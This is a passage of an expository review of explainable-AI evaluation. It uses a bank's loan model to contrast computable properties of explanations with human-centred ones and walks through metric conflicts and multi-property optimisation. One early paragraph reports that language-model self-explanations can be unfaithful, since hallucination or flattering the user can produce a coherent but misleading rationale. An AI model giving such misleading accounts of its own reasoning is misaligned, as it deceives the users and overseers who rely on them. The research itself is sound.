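# Human-Centred and Computational Properties of Explanations: What Can Be Optimised and What Needs Human Judgement

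## What an explanation is and the two kinds of property it can have

Explainable artificial intelligence, also called interpretable machine learning, is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a refusal. Many models have too many parts for anyone to read, so researchers build explanations of them, but they disagree about which explanations are good. A computer can calculate some of the qualities they look for from a formula, while others depend on how a reader interprets the explanation.

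Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, argue that people want explanations when they cannot write down everything they require of a model, a problem they call incompleteness. A bank may want its loan model to be fair but have no complete formula for fairness. Even if it lists the groups it must protect, there may be biases that nobody thought to list, and an explanation gives a person the chance to notice them. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that a system works, as with ad servers and postal-code sorting. This is some reason for caution about judging explanations by formula alone, since people tend to ask for them when they have no complete formula for what they want.

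### Models, inputs and forms of explanation

In *Does the Explanation Satisfy Your Needs?*, a survey of proposed properties of explanations, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as the information that the user receives from the model. They write E(f) for a global explanation, which describes the general behaviour of the model f, and E(f, x) for a local explanation, which concerns the model's output f(x) for one input x.

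Suppose a bank's model uses six features of each application: income, existing debt, missed payments, time in the current job, savings and gender. If the model rejects an applicant, an explanation of the rejection could take several forms.

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on the output. Here it might be −0.38 for income, −0.27 for debt, −0.16 for missed payments, −0.06 for time in the job, +0.04 for savings and −0.02 for gender, where a minus sign means that the feature counted against approval.
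- A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates f, either everywhere or only for inputs close to x. It might be a single rule: refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income and who has missed a payment. Because a surrogate makes predictions of its own, anyone can compare them with those of f.
- An example-based explanation shows cases from the data, such as three earlier applicants with similar records whom the bank also refused.
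- A self-explanation is available if f is a language model. The bank asks the model why it refused, and the model answers in words.

Chen and colleagues cover surrogates (within a wider class they call function-based explanations), attributions and examples. Self-explanations need separate treatment because a language model produces them the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process ties the stated reason to the real one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls them "questionably faithful" and points out that hallucination or a tendency to flatter the user can produce a coherent but misleading rationale. It also objects to the usual tests because the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs on the same input, so a single run proves little.

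Other evidence indicates that self-explanations carry some information about the model, though how much any one of them carries still needs checking. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave self-explanations to other models, which had to predict how the explained model would behave. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Beyond a modest level of capability, model size made little difference. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked each model for an edit to the input that would reverse its own answer, then checked whether the answer did reverse. Here, each doubling of model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. The two results can both be true, since finding an edit that reverses your own answer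 is a different skill from giving a reason that helps another model predict you.

### Two readers of one decision

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who might need an explanation of the bank's refusal. The applicant must decide what to change so that a future application succeeds. A compliance employee must decide whether the model relied on an illegal attribute such as gender. A person's task is what they use the explanation for, and these two tasks call for different explanations of the same f(x).

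The three largest entries in the attribution above are income, debt and missed payments. They make up 87% of the total weight, counting every entry as positive, and give the applicant a short list to act on. But a list of only these three leaves out the one entry that mattered to the compliance officer, which shows that the model counted gender slightly against this applicant.

The two readers also worry about different errors. Chen and colleagues note that an applicant needs a list without false positives, because if she pays off her debt after the explanation named it, the output should change. The officer worries about a false negative, where the explanation gives gender a score of zero although the model used it. Learning that the model rarely uses gender would not help the officer either, because, as Nofshin and colleagues point out, someone judging one decision needs to know what happened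 in that decision. An officer vetting the whole model before the bank adopts it would also want a global explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, which differ in how much they involve people.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank would give its own compliance officers actual decisions with explanations attached and count how many improper uses of gender they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a test needs a baseline, which is how well people do the task with explanations written by other people. This level of evaluation directly tests whether explanations achieve their goal, but it takes up the time of experts, who are few and expensive, and researchers sometimes shorten the task to make it bearable.

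Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, which lay volunteers can do. They might see an application with an explanation and predict the model's output (forward simulation), work out what would have to change for the model to approve it (counterfactual simulation), or pick the better of two explanations. Such experiments suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. The volunteers' results may not hold for compliance officers.

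Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher uses a formula as a proxy for explanation quality and shows that a new method scores better on it than older ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is appropriate mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the formula. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when experimenting on people would be unethical.

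Researchers seldom test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user interview" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the whole, had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed studies that used other words. In an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, the share was one in five. Some of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 omitted the number of participants, and many tested little more than whether people thought the method was explainable.

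### Computational and human-centred properties

Most of what researchers know about explanations therefore comes from formulas. Chen and colleagues group the formulas into four families: faithfulness (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does), robustness (how little it changes when the input changes slightly), compactness (how small it is) and homogeneity (whether it is equally good for different groups). They call these computational properties. A property is computational if a computer can calculate its value from a formula without observing anyone. The formula may need f, x, E(f, x) and some further data.

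They leave "human-centric" properties for others to organise. Their examples include how well the explanation fits the user's mental model (their internal picture of how the system works) and whether it encourages the right degree of reliance. They say such properties "can only be truly measured in user studies". A human-centred property, unlike a computational one, therefore depends on what a person understands, predicts, decides or feels after seeing the explanation.

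Mathematical notation is not enough to make a property computational. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a person who sees an input x, the model's output o and an explanation e, and who forms a mental model from them:

h : X → O ∪ {⊥}

Here X is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. For a new input x′, h(x′) is the output that the person expects from the model, or ⊥ if the person cannot tell. Researchers can define an exact score from h, such as how often h(x′) agrees with f(x′) when the person makes a prediction. But because h consists of a person's expectations, they have to ask that person to learn its values.

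Other papers draw the same distinction in different terms. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) separates machine-side metrics, which depend only on the explanation and the predictor, from human-side metrics, which require feedback from users. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, reports that recent reviews commonly divide evaluation methods into objective and human-centred ones. It also describes a different division, which does not line up with this one, between measures of the explanation itself and measures of its effects on users. One scheme it cites counts satisfaction with an explanation, which only a person can have, as a measure of the explanation itself.

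Two properties are hard to classify as either computational or human-centred. The first is compactness, which Chen and colleagues define as the cognitive effort of understanding an explanation. This effort depends on the reader, but the formulas they list measure size or spread, and they concede that one of these may not match how people think of complexity. Compactness is computational if it means size but human-centred if it means effort, and "cognitive labor" appears again in their list of human-centric properties. The second is overlap with human rationales, one of the scores in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. A computer can calculate it from stored annotations without anyone reading the new explanation. The score measures how closely the model's reasons resemble those that people once gave, not whether a reader now understands the model.

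### Three questions to ask of a property

Knowing which kind a property belongs to does not yet tell a bank what it can leave to software. For that, three questions help.

1. Can a computer calculate the property from the model and the explanation alone?
2. If it cannot, can anyone predict a person's response well enough for the prediction to stand in for the person?
3. Who decides how much of the property the explanation should have?

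A computer can count the features in an explanation of the loan model's output. It can also run a simple check on what an attribution implies about gender, by changing the applicant's gender, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether f(x) changes. It cannot calculate whether the applicant knows what to do after reading the explanation.

Whether something could replace a human reader has to be tested, and researchers already use several substitutes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses predictor models for a task that a human reader might have done. In their benchmark tests, Stradiotti and colleagues simulated experts' judgments by comparing each attribution with a list of features that ought to matter, which they took from clinical guidelines for the medical data. Such substitutes are only as good as their agreement with people on the same task, and that agreement may well be better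 for some properties than for others. A person's prediction of the model's output can be checked against a correct answer, but satisfaction can only be measured by what the person reports.

The third question remains even when the first is easy to answer. In the case of compactness, counting an explanation's features is trivial, but whether six or three is better depends on who is reading. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that some of the reasons are time and expertise. A decision at a hospital bedside leaves only seconds for an explanation, while someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours, and experts may prefer a larger explanation that includes facts they already know. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) built a method that optimises several properties at once. It finds the best explanation for a given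 set of weights on those properties, but the user has to set the weights.

In lending, they come partly from the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, publishes official comments on the notices that lenders must send when they refuse credit. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in the notice must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The CFPB requires accuracy but only gives advice on length, stating that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The comment cites no experiment for this number. A notice listing the four largest entries in the attribution above would serve the applicant reasonably well but would still leave out gender.

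The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same choice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned a customer down after an automated credit assessment, and EU data-protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the exact value the system had assigned her for each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step was concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept something much shorter, an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The expert's list would have been a sensible starting point for someone auditing the scoring system.

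## Faithfulness, robustness, compactness and homogeneity

Chen and colleagues arrived at their four families by collecting formulas from published papers. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), another version of the same survey, they went through five years of papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, followed up the references and searched for recurring terms. Almost every formula they found fits one of the four families. The few exceptions include measures of privacy, which matter because a detailed explanation can leak information about the training data.

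A computer can evaluate any of these formulas, but only after someone has specified part of it. Most faithfulness tests need a baseline, a value that represents an absent feature. Robustness needs a measure of distance between inputs, compactness a measure of size, and homogeneity a list of groups. Each choice involves a guess about the people who will read the explanation.

### Three tests of faithfulness

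Faithfulness is easiest to measure for a surrogate. If E(x) is the surrogate's prediction for input x, its average error is

error = (1/n) Σ L(f(x), E(x))

The sum runs over n inputs, and L is a loss, meaning any measure of how far apart two outputs are. If L is 1 when the bank's model and the surrogate rule disagree about an applicant and 0 when they agree, the error is the share of applicants on whom they disagree.

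An attribution makes no predictions, so researchers test it by changing the input x and observing how the model's output changes. They choose a baseline input x₀. For a set S of features, let drop(x, S) be x with the features in S reset to their values in x₀, and let keep(x, S) be x with every feature outside S reset. S usually contains the features with the largest attributions.

The first kind of test removes those features. A measure by DeYoung and colleagues called comprehensiveness is

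comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(drop(x, S))|

A high value is good, since removing important features should change the output. Subhash and colleagues treat this as a check for false positives. If S is limited to three features, an unimportant one takes the place of a feature whose removal would have changed the output.

The second kind keeps the features in S and removes the rest:

insufficiency = |f(x) − f(keep(x, S))|

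Here a low value is good. If S leaves out something important, the output will move, so this is a check for false negatives.

The third test is a rule about the numbers themselves. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

E(f, x)₁ + E(f, x)₂ + … + E(f, x)_K = f(x) − f(x₀)

K is the number of features, and E(f, x)ᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out one benefit of a rule like this in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They define the consistency of an explanation as the probability that another input with the same explanation has the same output. SHAP, a popular attribution method, satisfies a sum rule in which the baseline output is the same for every input, so two inputs with identical SHAP attributions must have identical outputs, and its consistency is perfect. An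 attribution made from the model's gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) has no such guarantee. But the sum rule only constrains the total, so an attribution can divide that total among the wrong features and still satisfy the rule.

### A model with two features

The three tests can conflict even for a very small model. Let f be "x₁ OR x₂", which outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

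| Test | What happens to the output | Attributions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1, so nothing changes | (0, 0) |
| Keep one feature alone | f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 1, the full output | (1, 1) |
| Sum rule | f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 | any pair that adds up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) |

The sum rule accepts (0.5, 0.5), but also (1, 0) and even (3, −2). To single out the even split, it needs help from another principle. The usual choice is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, give a formula that in this notation becomes

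φᵢ = (1/K) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are kept, and C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For x₁ there are two such sets. Adding x₁ to the empty set raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it to {x₂} changes nothing. The average change is therefore 0.5, and the same is true for x₂.

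Mixing the tests gives yet another answer. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which checks whether the attributions predict the effect of changing the input by an amount I:

infidelity = average over I of [I₁E₁ + … + I_K E_K − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Eᵢ is short for E(f, x)ᵢ, and lower infidelity is better. In the OR example, suppose the researcher removes x₁ alone, x₂ alone or both, each a third of the time. The best attribution is then (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9, compared with 1/6 for the even split (½, ½). If the researcher removes only one feature at a time, the best attribution is (0, 0) again.

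All of these numbers correctly describe something. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who has too much debt or has missed a payment, and an applicant has both problems. If she can fix only one, (0, 0) is the right answer for her, because fixing either one alone will not get her the loan. If someone asks whether the missed payment alone would have been enough for a refusal, the right answer is (1, 1), because either problem is enough by itself.

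The same pattern can hide discrimination from a check. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or is a woman, and a woman with a missed payment applies. If the compliance officer changes only her gender, the model still refuses, and the officer finds nothing wrong. To detect the discrimination, the officer would have to change both features together or look at women who had never missed a payment.

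### Disagreement on real models

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the conflict can arise without ties like those in the OR example. They construct a four-feature model whose score is 20 when all four features are present and never falls when a feature is added. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as S.

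| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Insufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric. The first has an infidelity of zero because each entry equals the drop in score when that feature alone is removed. But the two features it ranks highest are nearly useless without the others, so keeping only those two drops the score from 20 to 1.

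Such a model could be a curiosity, so it matters how often metrics conflict on models that people use. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a 2023 benchmark, tested attribution methods on nine image classifiers and five language models. They used five metrics:

- MoRF ("most relevant first") masks features from the highest-ranked down and averages the fall in the output.
- ABPC compares this fall with the one that results from masking the lowest-ranked features first.
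- Infidelity is the measure above.
- PScore compares an attribution with the average attribution across several models, on the theory that the average is roughly right.
- SynScore uses models trained on images with painted patches that reverse the correct label. The patch is then known to be the reason for the prediction, and the attribution should point to it.

Their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, show the problem. GradCAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are common attribution methods, and the last row gives the scores for random numbers.

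| Method | MoRF (high is good) | ABPC (high is good) | PScore (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | SynScore (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

GradCAM ranks first on three metrics and last of the three methods on the other two. It hardly beats random numbers on MoRF, probably because masking any part of an image tends to confuse the classifier. SynScore is the only metric with a known correct answer, but all three methods score almost perfectly on it, so it barely distinguishes them.

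Across all their pairs of models and methods, Li and colleagues found that ABPC, PScore and infidelity agree moderately. ABPC and PScore have a correlation of 0.58. Infidelity has correlations of −0.59 with PScore and −0.44 with ABPC, and these negative correlations indicate agreement because lower infidelity is better. MoRF has almost no correlation with PScore or infidelity, and its correlation with ABPC is only 0.29, even though both are built from the same masking procedure. A bank also cannot find the best method once and reuse it for other models, since integrated gradients did well on two ResNet models but not on ResNet-50, which has the same basic design.

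Larger and later studies still report conflicts between metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* covered 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and warns of a high risk that conflicting metrics will produce unreliable rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree.

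Reporting several scores is better than reporting one, but it leaves open what to do when they disagree. Li and colleagues standardise their five scores and add them up with equal weight. Three of the five overlap, so whatever those three have in common gets extra weight, and nobody has argued that it should. The total also can't be checked against an independent answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the correct attributions are usually unknown, so metrics can at best compare methods with one another.

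Shanklin and colleagues think that looking for the most accurate metric is a mistake, because the metrics test different claims. A list of features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The list doesn't show which is meant, so the people who use it have to decide. This is convincing for the OR example and the four-feature model, where there is no noise and every score is exact. On real models, some of the disagreement between metrics is probably also measurement error. Tomsett and colleagues found that some metrics depend strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented.

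Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in a refusal notice by computing Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and reporting the largest. Shanklin and colleagues work through an example of this procedure. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points evenly, so the first two factors get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore list late payments and inquiries.

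But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would take 4 points off, more than correcting any factor listed in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail in the OR case, where two factors each trigger the same penalty. Changing only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither factor would be counted as contributing to it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking without supplying a rule to replace it.

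### What a baseline means

All the tests above that remove a feature need a replacement value, or baseline. Bhatt and colleagues list several suggestions: an input for which the model's output is about zero, the average of the training data, or a value learned by another model. Subhash and colleagues add that attributions can depend heavily on the baseline, and that the right one varies with the task.

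Zero is a common default baseline, but it can be a bad one. For a loan application, an all-zero baseline describes an unusual applicant, with about the worst possible income but the best possible number of missed payments. Setting income to zero while leaving a large savings balance in place may also produce an application unlike any the model was trained on, in which case the model's output is little evidence of how it treats real applicants.

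The problem is worse for gender. If the bank codes women as 0 and men as 1, resetting a woman's gender to the baseline of 0 changes nothing, so the removal test and the Shapley value both give her gender an attribution of exactly zero. This happens even if the model lowers the score of every woman who applies. A compliance officer who took the zero to mean that gender played no part would be wrong, even though the attribution was calculated correctly.

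A good baseline matches the comparison the reader has in mind. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the applicant wants to know where she fell short. One of the CFPB's example methods does this, comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's income might look like her main problem even if it was high enough to pass.

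Someone must also decide which inputs to test. Dasgupta and colleagues show that their faithfulness measures depend on the inputs that come up in practice, so a score from one setting may not hold in another. In their example, explanations of an animal-recognition system could reasonably ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but the same explanations would be unfaithful in Australia. Similarly, a bank that moves into a new market has reason to test its explanations again.

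### Robustness and the choice of neighbours

People reuse explanations. An employee who has seen why the model refused one applicant will probably assume that the same reasons apply to someone with a similar record. Robustness formulas measure how risky this is. The best known, which also comes from Yeh and colleagues, is

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for a distance, and r is the largest distance at which x′ still counts as a neighbour of x. A low value means no neighbour has a very different explanation. A single neighbour with an unusual explanation can make the value high, so Bhatt and colleagues also define an average over the neighbourhood. They count only neighbours for which the model gives the same output as for x, since an explanation should be allowed to change when the output does.

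An explanation can have a low score and still be useless. For example, one that attributed every applicant's result to income would be perfectly robust. A correct explanation can also score badly. In the OR example, the Shapley attribution is (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) but (1, 0) at the neighbouring input (1, 0), where only x₁ can be responsible. The attribution moves by about 0.71 even though the output is 1 in both cases. Robustness is therefore worth having only in an explanation that is already faithful. The section "Optimising an explanation for chosen properties" discusses how far robustness and faithfulness conflict.

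A good explanation sometimes has to change. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, which made the models useless. Subhash and colleagues treat this as a test in which the explanation should change, because one that looks the same afterwards cannot have depended much on what the model had learned. They report that several methods for explaining images do poorly on tests of this kind.

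The distance in the formula determines which inputs count as alike. If the bank measures income in euros and uses ordinary distance, earning one euro more counts as much as missing one more payment. Rescaling the features fixes this, but it does not show which applicants the bank's staff would regard as similar. For the compliance officer, the most important pairs to compare are applications that differ only in gender. A measure by Dai and colleagues treats such pairs separately and requires the explanation to change by about as much as the output.

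A small change to the pixels of a medical scan can move the region an explanation highlights away from a tumour, even though the model's output stays the same and a doctor would see no difference between the two scans. Agarwal and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between two inputs by comparing the model's internal activations instead of the pixels. By that measure the scans may be far apart, and the change in explanation may look reasonable. This helps an engineer who wants to know whether the explanation follows the model, but it is little help to the doctor, who will expect two scans that look identical to have the same explanation.

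### Compactness and the effort of reading

For attributions, Bhatt and colleagues measure compactness by its opposite, complexity. They first work out each feature's share of the total, ignoring minus signs:

pᵢ = |E(f, x)ᵢ| / (|E(f, x)₁| + … + |E(f, x)_K|)

Complexity is then the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

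Complexity is 0 when one feature has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K features have equal weight. The loan attribution from the previous section has a complexity of 1.42, out of a maximum of 1.79.

Another measure, by Nguyen and Martínez, is the smallest number of top features needed to keep the expected error within a chosen limit. In the OR example that number is one, since either feature alone fixes the output at 1. If complexity is measured by entropy instead, the attributions (0.5, 0.5) have the highest possible complexity for two features, while (1, 0) has none. Someone who wanted the most compact attribution allowed by the sum rule would therefore give all the credit to one feature, without any basis in the model.

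Two small changes to the loan attribution show that entropy can fall without making the explanation easier to read. Deleting the entry for gender lowers complexity from 1.42 to 1.35 but makes the compliance officer's job impossible. Combining income and debt into "repayment capacity" lowers it much further, to 0.95. The list is shorter, but the applicant has to find out what repayment capacity is and which of her figures went into it.

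Experiments suggest that new concepts of this sort are hard for readers. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time, and made them about aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one version of the study, participants recommended food for an alien based on its mood and surroundings. In the other, they recommended medicine based on its symptoms, which was meant to feel like a higher-stakes decision.

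They varied three things:

- Size, meaning the number of lines in the rule set and the number of terms in each line's recommendation.
- New concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. A chunk is a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. Some versions gave it a name and defined it at the top, while others wrote it out in full each time.
- Repetition, meaning the number of lines in which the same condition appeared.

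Lage and colleagues tested each of these with both food and medicine, making six experiments. In each experiment, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recorded how long participants took, whether they answered correctly and how hard they found the explanation to use on a scale from 1 to 5.

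New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across the tasks and in both settings. Formulas that only count the parts of a rule set can miss this difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues, for example, measure a rule set's complexity by its number of rules, its number of conditions and how often features overlap between a rule's outer and inner conditions. None of these counts would show that a rule depended on an unfamiliar concept. Narayanan and colleagues, whose work Subhash and colleagues also cover, count concepts separately, which fits the evidence better.

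It is less clear that shorter explanations are better in general. Lage and colleagues expected longer rule sets to slow people down, and they cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to simulate a house-price model from a longer explanation. But they also cite Kulesza and colleagues, who found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system, and two papers in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. In a study of advice to doctors, Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations led to too much reliance on the system, while short ones reduced trust in it.

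The alien experiments are from 2019 and used short, artificial rules, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an attribution or a self-explanation. They also removed the influence of readers' prior knowledge, which matters in practice. Grouping helps when the groups are familiar. Lage and colleagues point out that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember for someone who recognises three American agencies in them. "Repayment capacity" may well save time for a loan officer who uses the term every day, but the applicant has to learn it from the notice. The entropy formula doesn't account for this difference and gives a complexity of 0.95 for both readers.

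### Homogeneity and the choice of groups

An explanation method can be faithful on average and still work badly for some people. Homogeneity formulas look for this by calculating another property, nearly always faithfulness, separately for each group. Subhash and colleagues take their examples from Balagopalan and colleagues. For a surrogate, let A_g be the share of people in group g for whom its prediction agrees with the model's, and let A be the same share for everyone. Two measures of the gap are

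maximum gap = max over g of (A − A_g)

mean gap = the average of |A_g − A_h| over all pairs of groups g and h

The maximum gap measures how far the worst-served group falls below the overall figure. The mean gap measures how much the groups differ from one another. Both are ideally zero, but a surrogate that was wrong about 30% of applicants in every group would also score zero on both.

The gaps depend on how the bank divides people into groups. Suppose it has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men among its applicants. Its surrogate agrees with the model for 96% of younger women and older men, but for only 84% of older women and younger men. If the bank compares women with men, or younger people with older people, agreement is 90% in both groups and the gap is zero. If it compares all four groups, the maximum gap from the overall average is 6 percentage points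 and the mean gap between pairs of groups is 8.

A computer could search every combination of recorded features, but the groups would soon become so small that some would show large gaps by chance. It also could not examine a group the bank had never recorded. In practice, someone has to decide which differences between people matter. The law lists protected characteristics, but that settles only part of the question.

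Even with the right groups, making the gap as small as possible may not be desirable. Subhash and colleagues point to evidence that forcing equal performance across groups can leave people worse off overall. If the bank closed the gap by making its surrogate less accurate for younger women and older men, its score on the formula would improve, but no applicant would have a better explanation.

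## Optimising an explanation for chosen properties

Given a formula that scores an attribution's faithfulness, a computer can search for the attribution with the best score, instead of calculating one by some recipe and then scoring it. Several familiar methods already do this without presenting it that way. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), who introduced the infidelity measure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved that the choice of input changes determines which attribution minimises it. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the model's gradient. For a certain random choice of which features to set to zero, multiplying the best attribution by the feature values gives the Shapley value. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of f near x and uses its coefficients as attributions, which Subhash and colleagues note are optimal for a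 local version of infidelity.

Each of these methods targets one property and does not control the others. Property Optimized Explanations (POE), the method by Tadesse and colleagues from the first section, optimises several at once. They proposed it in 2024 and revised it in 2025.

### A weighted sum of losses

POE gives each property a loss, which is low when the explanation has much of the property. It then looks for the attributions that minimise

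total loss = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + …

The user sets the weights λ. In the losses, aₙ is the attribution for input xₙ, with one number aₙₖ for each feature k, and gₙ is the model's gradient at xₙ.

- Faithfulness: Σₙ ‖aₙ − gₙ‖². This version, gradient matching, penalises any departure from the gradient. An alternative, function matching, is Σₙ (aₙ · xₙ − f(xₙ))², where the dot means multiplying each attribution by its feature's value and adding up the results.
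- Robustness: Σₙ,ₘ sₙₘ ‖aₙ − aₘ‖², where sₙₘ is the similarity of inputs n and m. An alternative replaces the sum over m with the largest difference.
- Smoothness: Σₙ Σⱼ,ₖ tⱼₖ (aₙⱼ − aₙₖ)², where tⱼₖ is the similarity of features j and k. This makes most sense for images, where neighbouring pixels should usually have similar attributions.
- Complexity: Σₙ Σₖ |aₙₖ|, the total size of all the attributions.

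Of the two versions of faithfulness, gradient matching constrains the attributions more. Only the gradient itself scores perfectly on it. Function matching constrains one sum per input, so with several features many different attributions can score perfectly. The complexity loss differs from the entropy measure in the previous section because halving every attribution halves the loss but leaves the entropy unchanged.

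### Two applicants and one feature

Suppose the bank's model looks only at income. Each extra €1,000 adds 4 points to an applicant's score until income reaches €30,000, and beyond that more income adds nothing. One applicant earns €29,000 and another earns €31,000, so the gradients are 4 and 0 points per €1,000. Call their attributions a and b. With a weight of 1 on faithfulness and r on robustness, the total loss is

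(a − 4)² + (b − 0)² + r(a − b)²

This counts the pair of applicants once. The sum in POE counts it twice, which has the same effect as doubling r. At the minimum both derivatives are zero:

(a − 4) + r(a − b) = 0

b − r(a − b) = 0

Adding the equations gives a + b = 4, so the mean attribution stays at 2 whatever the value of r. Subtracting the second from the first gives

a − b = 4/(1 + 2r)

The difference therefore shrinks from 4 towards zero as r grows.

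| r | Attributions | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Very large | nearly 2 and 2 | nearly 8 | nearly 0 |

No row is better than another on both losses. But attributions of 4 and 2, which have a loss of 4 on each property, are a bad choice because 3 and 1 are just as robust and more faithful. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual terminology. One explanation Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs. Changing r moves the result along this front.

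### Fixed inputs and new ones

Once the bank fixes the list of applicants, the unknowns are a finite set of numbers, one for each feature of each applicant. The gradients are known, and the losses for gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness are all sums of squared differences. Their weighted sum is therefore a quadratic function of the unknowns, and minimising it is a quadratic program. With non-negative similarities the function is bowl-shaped, so the computer can find the lowest point by solving linear equations, as in the example.

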